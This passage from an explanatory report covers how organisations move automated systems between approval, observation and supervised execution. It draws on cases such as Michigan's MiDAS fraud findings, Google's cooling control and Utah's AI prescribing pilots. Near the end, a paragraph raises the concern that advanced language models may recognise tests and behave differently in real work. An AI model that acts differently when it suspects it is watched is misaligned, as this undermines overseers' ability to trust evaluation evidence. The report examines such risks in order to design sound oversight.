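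Changes other than a loss of skill might explain why doctors found fewer adenomas without the software after its introduction. Every centre adopted the software, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. Even examinations with the software's help found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the rate before the introduction. Unless the software was useless, a loss of unaided skill alone should not have lowered that rate, which suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had changed too. The study is a good reason to test supervisors regularly, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lose.

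The drill at the shop would also help here, because it gives the manager practice. It has to include the unusual cases she would face in a real breakdown, such as a supplier's sudden price rise, not just fifty easy ones.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People who use coding agents choose supervised execution more often as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data from February 2026, reported by the technology site The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

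Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a person who watches a whole task may well notice more than one who grows tired while clicking through prompts.

But the same figures could also result from worse oversight. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 times in 1,000 turns, always for a good reason. If 100 of those turns needed an interruption, she caught 90% of the problems, but if she had given the agent harder work and 300 turns needed one, she caught only 30%. A new user who interrupts only 50 times may have prevented another 45 problems by refusing them at the prompt, and refusals don't count as interruptions. The figures also don't show whether a user stopped the agent before or after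 it did damage, such as deleting files.

The groups may also differ in other ways, since people who like working with few checks may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic notes, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted more independence and took a while to change the setting. Anthropic also concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. That may be true of the models' abilities, but it doesn't show how well people supervise models that have more latitude.

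In a later report, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Few people can watch a screen attentively for that long, so software does much of the supervising.

### Alerts and stop controls

The damage from a repeated fault grows until someone stops it. If the faulty system does harm *r* times an hour, each instance costs ℓ, and it takes *t*₁ hours to notice the fault and *t*₂ to stop it, the loss is

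*r* · (*t*₁ + *t*₂) · ℓ

If the overnight £10 cut in the dehumidifier's price was a mistake, it cost the shop £400, because forty units sold in the seven hours before the manager looked. An alert that led to a stop within an hour would have limited the loss to about £60 on about six sales.

The alert should track something other than the optimiser's objective. If an optimiser shortens the returns period to raise profit, the profit figures will look excellent and an alert on profit will not trigger. Complaints, cancelled orders and returns would reveal the problem, though some of them only after weeks.

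Alerts have miss rates and false-alarm rates like any other check, and a manager woken every night will soon turn off her phone. The shop can reduce this problem by using two thresholds. For a small anomaly, the software could freeze the price of one product until morning, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It would call the manager only for a large anomaly, such as a sale at a tenth of the usual price.

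A stop control has to work independently of the optimiser. The price database could revoke the optimiser's write permission, and should also discard any queued changes, since otherwise the bad prices would keep arriving after the stop. Whoever is on duty should be able to use the stop control without asking a superior. Some stops can be automatic, like the denial limits that halt a coding agent. The shop should time a practice stop now and then, because *t*₂ is easy to measure and people tend to guess it too low.

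### Trying a change before it counts

Releasing changes in stages limits the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. If the optimiser has 300 prices to change, it could change 15 on the first night and the rest two days later. If the cost data is wrong for every product and someone notices before the second stage, the shop gets 15 bad prices instead of 300. Staging is less effective against rare faults. If one change in a hundred is harmful, a first batch of 15 has only a 14% chance of containing one.

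Companies have a lot of experience with staging when they manage database indexes automatically. An index is a sorted list that lets a database find the rows it needs without reading a whole table. It speeds up some queries, but it takes up storage, and the database has to update it whenever the data change. Choosing indexes by hand takes expertise and time, so several companies let software create and delete them in live databases without asking anyone.

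Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026), in *AIM*, describe the index manager that Meta runs on thousands of databases. It first builds the proposed indexes on a copy of the database and can replay real traffic there. One of its conditions applies to every single query *q*:

new cost(*q*) ≤ (1 + *λ*) · old cost(*q*)

where *λ* is the largest slowdown that the company will tolerate. A big improvement on average therefore can't excuse ruining one query. The shop could use the same kind of condition to stop the optimiser from raising total profit by driving away the customers of one department. In Meta's tests, the manager rebuilt sets of indexes from nothing that performed about as well as those of its specialists, and continuous tuning saved about 2% of the processing capacity for this kind of work.

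Oracle's software tests candidate indexes in the live database but hides them from users. Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues explain in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* that Oracle decided against using copies because a full copy of a large database is expensive, and a replay usually covers only the main queries and may leave out the updates that an index slows down. A candidate begins as a description that takes up no space. If the database's planner would use the index, the software builds it, still hidden, and runs past queries with it. The index becomes visible to users only if a query improves by more than a set threshold. A cap on computing resources keeps the tests from slowing down ordinary work.

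*Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026) compares indexes recommended by a standard tool and by a language model, and finds that checking the recommendations often takes significantly more resources than producing them, mostly because the indexes have to be built. As AI makes proposals easier to produce, checking will probably take up a growing share of the resources, and companies will be tempted to skip it.

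### Reversing a change automatically

Some faults appear only after release, so the software also needs a way to undo its changes. Das, Grbic and colleagues reported in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (2019) that Microsoft's service recommended indexes for every database on its cloud platform, automatically applied its recommendations to a large fraction of those databases, and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of them.

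The service compares performance before and after each automatic change. According to Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance*, this check takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. If performance gets worse at any point, the service reverses the change at once. Microsoft's earlier *Improved Automatic Tuning boosts your Azure SQL Database performance* reports that the company had cut the time to react to a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less. By the formula above, this removes more than nine tenths of the loss.

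The service automatically checks only the changes it makes itself. If an administrator applies a recommendation with a typed command, the service doesn't check the result and won't reverse it. Recommendation mode can therefore be riskier than supervised execution in this product. A shop could make the same mistake by monitoring the optimiser's price changes but not the manager's.

Deciding that performance has got worse is a statistical problem, because a query's running time varies anyway. For a related feature that corrects the plans by which a database runs its queries, Microsoft now uses Welch's t-test. The test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

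*t* = (*x̄*₂ − *x̄*₁) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *x̄* is the average running time before or after the change, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of runs. Suppose a query slows from 100 to 110 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 40 both times. After 20 runs on each side, *t* is 0.8, which could easily be chance. After 200 runs it is 2.5, which is fairly good evidence of a slowdown. The software rechecks as more runs come in, waiting longer between checks, until it can decide.

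A query that runs every minute reaches 200 runs in less than four hours, but a monthly report would take almost 17 years and has only about a one in ten chance of running during a 72-hour check. Yadav and colleagues give monthly reports as a reason Meta needs a permanent detector as well as its tests on copies. The detector tracks the average processing time of each kind of query and flags an automatically created index for removal if the index has slowed a query. Meta also splits large databases across many machines, and a slowdown on only a few of them is hard to spot quickly.

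A reversal can be partial. If a new Oracle index slows down one query and helps ten others, the software keeps the index and returns the slow query to its old plan. A shop could likewise keep a successful round of price cuts and restore only the dehumidifier's previous price.

It is tempting to judge such a service by the share of its changes that it reverses, but that share is ambiguous. If a fraction *p* of changes is harmful, and the software reverses a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of the good ones, the share it reverses is

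*R* = *p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

An *R* of 10% could mean that 10% of the changes were bad and the software caught them all, or that 20% were bad and it caught half. The company can tell which only by examining some of the changes that the software left in place.

Indexes are also unusually easy to reverse. Deleting one restores the old state almost completely, and any harm is a measurable delay that shows up within hours, whereas a payment to a fraudster has none of these properties.

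### Auditing a sample

An audit examines completed actions, usually a sample of them. Take the company that makes 10,000 payments a quarter, 50 of them harmful. If it audits a random 2%, an auditor looks at 200 payments, and the expected number of harmful ones among them is

200 × 50/10,000 = 1

Often there will be none. Each harmful payment has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 50 do is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the auditor recognises only a share *d* of the harmful payments she sees, the chance that an audit of a share *s* turns up none of *H* harmful actions is about

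(1 − *s*·*d*)^*H*

An audit has a 40% chance of reporting no errors if it is done by the careful reviewer, who catches 90% of errors, and an 87% chance if it is done by the hasty reviewer, who catches 14%.

A clean result is weak evidence even when the auditor is perfect. If 200 random payments contain no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (roughly three divided by the sample size). That would be 150 harmful payments in the quarter, three times the actual 50. A perfect auditor would need to examine about 580 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

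The company can catch many more harmful payments by auditing more where the risk is higher. Of the 50 harmful payments, 40 are among the 800 to new suppliers. If the auditor spends 150 of her 200 checks on new suppliers and 50 on the rest, she can expect to find between seven and eight harmful payments instead of one. To estimate the total number of harmful payments, she must weight the two groups differently, because each payment she checks represents about five payments to new suppliers or 184 to other suppliers. A single harmful payment among the 50 she checks from other suppliers would therefore add 184 to the estimate, and the company should check more payments from that group before drawing any conclusion.

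Within each group, the choice of payments to audit should stay random and unpredictable. Otherwise staff, suppliers or an optimiser that learns from the audits may work out which payments nobody checks.

Even so, an audit of 200 payments prevents very little loss directly, because it leaves the other 9,800 unchecked. Its main use is to estimate *p*, which the company needs to decide whether the payments should go back to approval mode. The audit can do this only if the auditor has better information than the system had. If she compares a forged invoice with the amount paid, they will match, so she has to phone the supplier to detect the forgery.

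### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan ran a decision system called MiDAS with almost none of these safeguards. It decided whether people who had claimed unemployment benefit had committed fraud, and it set the penalties. According to Government Technology, it worked without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and some of the cases it decided went back to 2007.

The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud cases from this period in which the person had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the number of reversals follows:

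| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (about 44,100) |

The computer alone made about 60 of these findings a day, and the agency later withdrew about 50 of every 60. The often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, smaller review that overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

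The gap of 41 percentage points doesn't measure what the investigators contributed, because cases weren't randomly assigned to them and the ones they received may have been stronger or more complicated. A reversal also doesn't always mean the person owed nothing. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

The 44% figure is more troubling because a person was involved in all of those cases. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), explains much of it. The report covers 14,454 findings with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter of a year.

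Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who sees only the quarterly total can't tell her apart from someone who did. He needs a weekly breakdown from the employer, and the agency found that employers were often slow to provide one. If no findings had been reversed because of averaging, the reversal rate would have been 13% instead of 47.5%. Most of the staff's errors therefore came from averaging, a method the computer also used.

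A small audit in the first week could have exposed the problem after about 400 findings instead of 40,000. In a random sample of 20 of the computer's findings, about 17 would have been wrong. The auditor would have needed the right information, though, because an auditor working from the quarterly totals would have confirmed most of the same mistakes.

### Why the refunds did not undo the harm

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and in February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by committing to the new practices (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). It finished reviewing the cases in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million, when some of the fraud findings were almost four years old.

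In the meantime the state had acted on them. The Associated Press (2017) reports that people faced penalties, had part of their wages taken and lost tax refunds, and that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people only in July 2017. If someone lost her flat after falling behind on the rent in 2014 because the state was taking part of her pay, repaying the money later did not get the flat back.

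The agency owed money in only 13% of the reversals covered by the interim report, and in many cases it had never collected any of the penalty. The people who were owed nothing had still spent years with a fraud finding against them. A lawyer for some of the claimants told Michigan Public (2017) that the refunds were "a drop in the bucket".

Correction was also slow because the people affected often couldn't ask for it. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* quotes a claimants' advocate who said that some never received the notice and took more than a year to find out what had happened. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit that year found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Under these conditions, the number of appeals is a poor measure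 of the number of errors. Only 4,955 cases from the whole period went through the appeals process, while the agency later reversed roughly 44,100 findings without an appeal.

The state also had trouble finding everyone it had wronged. By February 2019 nearly 40,000 residents had received refunds, according to State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), but the state was still asking the public to help it reach about 500 others it owed money. Replacing the software took even longer. The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote that work on a new $78 million system had begun only the year before.

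Software can delete a fraud finding, just as it can delete a database index, but other people and systems may have acted on the finding by then. Once a finding had led to a tax seizure or a criminal charge, deleting it changed only the agency's own record. The agency could have let the computer flag suspicious claims by itself, since a flag is easy to remove, and held back every penalty until the employer had supplied weekly wages and a person had checked them.

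## Starting in observation, moving up and moving back

Michigan could have discovered its averaging error without penalising anyone by running MiDAS in observation mode for a few weeks while investigators with weekly wage records decided the same claims by hand. An organisation can use the results of such a run to decide which actions to move to a higher mode.

### How to run a system in observation mode

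The shop should first freeze the optimiser, keeping the same software version, settings, data sources and hard rules for the whole run. If the supplier updates the software in the third week, the log will mix decisions from two systems. Before the run starts, the shop should also write down what counts as a harmful error for each kind of action, because people can easily excuse a strange price once they know where it came from.

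Each night the software logs the optimiser's price and the data behind it, and the manager sets her own price without seeing the optimiser's. When the two differ, both might still be reasonable, as £139 and £145 could be. A colleague who knows the business should judge the two prices in random order, without knowing which came from the optimiser. He should also judge a sample of the cases where the prices matched, because the manager and the optimiser may have relied on the same out-of-date cost.

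Rechecking only the cases where a reviewer disagrees with a system makes the system look better than it is. The health technology company Doctronic runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI renews existing prescriptions and a doctor checks each renewal first. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. When the first doctor asked for more information instead of approving, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting approval by either doctor as agreement raises the rate to 97%. These second reviews can only raise the rate, so a fair test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor.

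Disagreements also differ in how much they matter. Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

Suppose the shop's run produces 2,000 pairs of decisions, and the colleague finds these harmful errors:

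| Kind of action | Decisions | Optimiser's errors | Manager's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes of up to 3% | 1,800 | 2 | 12 |
| Larger price changes | 150 | 6 | 3 |
| Prices for new products | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 2,000 | 18 | 17 |

On small price changes, which are 90% of the work, the optimiser made a sixth as many errors as the manager, but on new products it was wrong one time in five. The shop could reasonably move small changes to a higher mode and keep the rest in their current mode. The totals alone would give it no reason to change anything, because they are almost equal.

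### What the log leaves out

An observation run shows which prices the optimiser would have chosen, but not what would have happened if the shop had used them. If the optimiser chose £139 for the dehumidifier and the manager kept it at £149, the shop knows how many it sold at £149 but can only guess how many it would have sold at £139. The colleague can judge whether £139 was sensible, but nobody can measure the profit the shop would have made at that price.

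The log also leaves out changes that the optimiser would cause. A rival might match its price cuts, or customers might learn to wait for them. The effect of repeated price changes is especially easy to miss, because the optimiser starts each night from the manager's price, not its own. Ten daily rises of 5% would take the dehumidifier to £243, but they appear in the log as ten harmless proposals of about £156.

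Engineers ran into the first of these problems when they tried to learn from a cooling plant's records. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-management company Trane on software that learns to cool large buildings with less energy. The engineers had less than a year of records from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules and so made many of the same choices throughout. A model trained on these records often made no use of the controller's choices and predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone. Its predictions scored well because the choices hardly varied, but it was useless for deciding what to do differently.

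The engineers tested for this fault by having the model predict how energy use would change if they moved a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, then comparing the prediction with what specialists expected. The shop could similarly check that the optimiser forecasts lower sales at higher prices.

A small live trial can supply the missing outcomes. Luo and colleagues ran the plant with their software and the old controller on alternate days for three months, so that both faced similar weather and demand. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The shop could likewise let the optimiser price 15 easily restocked products in alternate weeks. But if customers delay purchases until the cheaper week, the trial will exaggerate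 the benefit of cutting prices.

### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Google had already moved a cooling system from recommendation mode to supervised execution in its own data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the earlier system. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data, used records from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a site would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. On the one day shown in detail, efficiency improved soon after the recommendations began and worsened when they stopped.

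Two years later the software was operating the cooling equipment itself. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the idea came from the data-centre operators. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In the cost formula, their complaint was about *c*, the cost of human involvement. We can't infer from it how many bad recommendations they had been catching.

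Google replaced the operators' prior checks with several automatic ones. Every five minutes the software reads the sensors, considers possible actions and discards any in which it has low confidence. It checks the best remaining action against safety limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. If the software breaks a safety limit anyway, control passes to a neutral state without jolting the equipment. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older rule-based controls then take over.

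Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, the efficiency improvement rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more data. Their baseline is the sites' past performance, so the weather or changes to the equipment could explain part of the gain. The 30% also isn't comparable with the earlier 40%, which came from a test and used a different measure. Gamble and Gao don't say how often operators intervened or the automatic handover occurred, and another company would need those numbers to decide whether to copy the move.

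No later savings figure for Google's own data centres appears to be public. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats the 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may be of little use to other operators in estimating their own savings. The two trials with Trane are better evidence because the old controller ran on alternate days. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that they are field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

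### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
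|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a shop that finds one bad price would need roughly 47,000 cases instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

The cases also have to be independent, which they rarely are. One wrong figure from a supplier can make the prices of a hundred products wrong on the same night. If errors always came in batches of 100, 30,000 clean cases would count as only about 300 independent ones, and the bound on the error rate would be 1%.

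The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed each failure. If the checker recognises only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). The hasty reviewer from the invoice example catches 14%, so 30,000 cases she passed as clean would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,400. A long history of approvals is therefore weak evidence for removing the approval step, unless tests with planted errors have shown that the reviewer catches most problems.

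How many clean cases are enough depends on the stakes. Leaving out false blocks, an organisation can drop a review when *pdL* is less than *c*. Putting in the upper bound of 3/*n* for *p* gives

*n* > 3*dL*/*c*

If a careful review costs $5 and catches 90% of errors, the payments company needs 1,080 clean cases before it can drop the review when an error costs $2,000, and 108,000 when an error costs $200,000. This standard is cautious, since the true failure rate is probably below the upper bound. Some actions happen too rarely to qualify. A shop that launches 50 products a year would need more than 20 years to collect 1,080 cases.

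### Utah's acne pilot

A pilot in Utah loosens supervision of an AI prescribing app after fixed numbers of patients. The app, from the start-up Nolla Health, uses photographs of a patient's face and answers to questions about their health to prescribe a treatment for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards every day. In the third stage, doctors review a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

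In this report's terms, the pilot moves from approval mode to supervised execution, first with a full audit and then with a sampled one. Some descriptions end the second stage at the 500th patient, but in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says it covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100.

If the doctors found no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A system that harmed one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of passing this first stage, though one that harmed one in ten would almost certainly fail. Finding no harmful prescription among the first 500 patients lowers that upper limit to 0.6%. But if one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition that looks like acne, there is a 61% chance that none of those 500 has it.

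These bounds apply only to failures that the doctors count. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96% agreement, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be less than 2%, so the result depends on which disagreements count as harmful. Nolla's adviser also says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases would be stronger evidence than the first 100 patients if they resembled the pilot's patients and someone independent had judged the results.

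A bound of 0.6% may be good enough here because the AI treats only adults with mild or moderate acne and can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments. Patients check in weekly, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working. The same bound would be too high for a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding.

Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions has a larger first stage but also covers many more drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If doctors found no errors, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 1.2% for the first stage and 0.3% for the second. But with about 190 drugs on the list, 250 prescriptions averages little more than one per drug, and a few common drugs could account for most of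 them.

The state has since corrected this. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions on its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. A good record with blood pressure tablets no longer helps an antidepressant qualify.

### The case for earned autonomy

The cooling system and the Utah pilots are examples of earned autonomy. A system starts with little authority, gains more as good evidence builds up, and loses it if the evidence turns bad. New medicines reach the public in a similar way, through trials on growing numbers of people. This approach limits how many people are exposed while the organisation knows least about the system. The evidence also comes from real work, which often contains problems that nobody thought to put in a test.

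Earned autonomy gives companies a reason to collect good evidence, as long as a system can't earn it through time alone. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule". A clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and it doesn't advance if it misses a benchmark. The company can propose benchmarks, but the office and the regulator must approve them. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil argue that separating permission from capability makes it easier to raise or lower a system's autonomy in steps, because the company doesn't have to reassess what the system can do each time.

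A past record is useful only if the future resembles it, and conditions change. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift for months, then jump when someone recalibrates them. Their software also saved less energy in hot weather with heavy loads, so a trial in a cool month would have overstated the savings.

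A few unfamiliar cases can raise the failure rate well above what a long record suggests. Suppose the shop has 3,000 clean price changes, which puts the failure rate below 0.1%. If 5% of next year's changes involve a kind of product the optimiser has never priced, and it fails on one in ten of those, the overall rate will be at least 0.5%. The shop can reduce this risk by granting permission only for conditions that the record covers. If the trial included supplier costs between £80 and £160, a product that costs £300 should still need approval.

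New versions are harder to handle because every update makes the old record less relevant. In Doctronic's pilot, doctors thought 31% of the AI's referrals to them were overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's chief executives said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well be an improvement, but a version that approves more renewals may also approve more bad ones, so the 91% agreement rate wouldn't automatically apply to it.

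Requiring a full new record for every version can be impractical. A shop that makes 300 price decisions a night needs 100 nights to reach 30,000. If the supplier updates the optimiser every 30 days, no version gets beyond 9,000 decisions, which can at best show a failure rate below 1 in 3,000. The shop can replay old cases through each new version and look closely at every decision that changes. It can also run the new version in observation mode while the old one keeps setting prices.

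Luo and colleagues retrained their software every day on the latest data, so freezing it for a month would have removed one of its main advantages. For a system like this, the organisation has to test the updating process as well as the current version. Forty independent updates without a harmful one would put the rate of harmful updates below about 7.5%, but daily updates aren't independent, because each model learns from nearly the same data as the one before.

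The hardest objection to answer is that some advanced language models can recognise a test and may behave differently outside it, so clean results are weak evidence of how they behave in real work. Suppose a model behaves well in all 30,000 test cases but recognises 95% of them as tests. Only the other 1,500 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its error rate is 0.2% instead of 0.01%. In practice, nobody may know what share it recognised.

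Observation mode avoids part of this problem by using real cases, but a model could still work out that its proposals have no effect if, for example, it proposed £139 yesterday and sees today that the price is still £149. Random audits of live work are more informative because the actions take effect. But these audits begin only after the model can act, so the organisation should first limit the worst loss with hard rules that hold however the model behaves. The concern about detecting tests hardly applies to a simple price optimiser, which cannot represent the idea of a test.

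Earned autonomy therefore works best for frequent actions that the organisation can reverse cheaply. A shop can record thousands of small price changes in a few weeks, build a new record after an update, and lose little money on a mistake. A person should keep approving rare decisions with permanent effects, because the organisation can't collect enough cases to support a promotion, and the other objections weaken whatever record it has.

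### When to move back

An organisation should decide what would move a system to a lower mode before it moves the system up. Afterwards there is money at stake, and every bad result will seem to have a special explanation. The shop might adopt these triggers for small price changes under supervised execution:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A single error costs more than £5,000 or does harm that the shop can't reverse | All small changes return to approval the same day |
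| A weekly audit of 100 random changes finds three or more harmful ones | All small changes return to approval |
| Supplier costs or sales leave the range that the record covers | The affected products return to approval |
| The supplier changes the software, or the shop changes its data sources or objective | The new version starts in observation |
| Hard rules block twice the usual share of proposals | Small changes return to approval until someone finds the cause |
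| Alerts, logs or the stop control fail, or no trained person is on duty | Prices stay frozen until the problem is solved |

The threshold in the audit trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. Suppose the shop accepts a failure rate of 0.5%. At that rate, three or more harmful changes in a sample of 100 would occur by chance in 1.4% of weeks, or about three times in four years. If the rate rose to 5%, the trigger would have an 88% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. A threshold of two would detect it slightly more often but cause almost five false alarms a year.

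Moving down should be much easier than moving up. Google's operators can leave AI control whenever they choose, and Utah can end a pilot at any time for any reason. In the shop, anyone who can use the stop control should also be able to return the optimiser to approval mode, while a promotion should need the full evidence and a second signature. A false alarm means a few days of extra work, and people who expect to be blamed for one will wait too long to move down.

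Once the shop has repaired a fault, the optimiser is a new version. It should return to its earlier mode only after performing well on new cases, including ones like those that caused the failure.

### Keeping the lower mode usable

A lower mode works only if people are available to run it. Suppose the optimiser makes 300 price changes a night and each takes three minutes to review carefully. Returning to approval mode would then create 15 hours of work a day. If the shop kept only one manager, she would have to rush or leave most of the changes waiting.

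The shop therefore needs a plan for the reduced service it could provide. The manager might review the 60 most important changes, which takes three hours, while the other products keep yesterday's prices. Google's data centres can fall back on their older rule-based controls, so nobody has to operate the cooling by hand. The shop could keep a simple pricing rule as a backup too, but it has to test the rule regularly, because a backup unused for two years may rely on data that no longer exist.

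A monthly drill may not keep the manager's skills current enough for the decisions that will still need a person. The shop could also have her price a random 5% of products every week without seeing the optimiser's proposals. If the optimiser adds £2,000 a week to profit, this costs roughly £100 a week. It also lets the shop keep comparing her prices with the optimiser's. If only the optimiser's results worsen, the fault is probably in the software, but if both worsen, the market has probably changed.

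The shop should also keep enough trained people to cover holidays and resignations. After a long run without trouble, it will be tempted to cut these jobs because the people in them will seem to have little to do. If it cuts them, it should recalculate the loss from a failure, because each fault will then last until the shop can hire and train someone to set prices.
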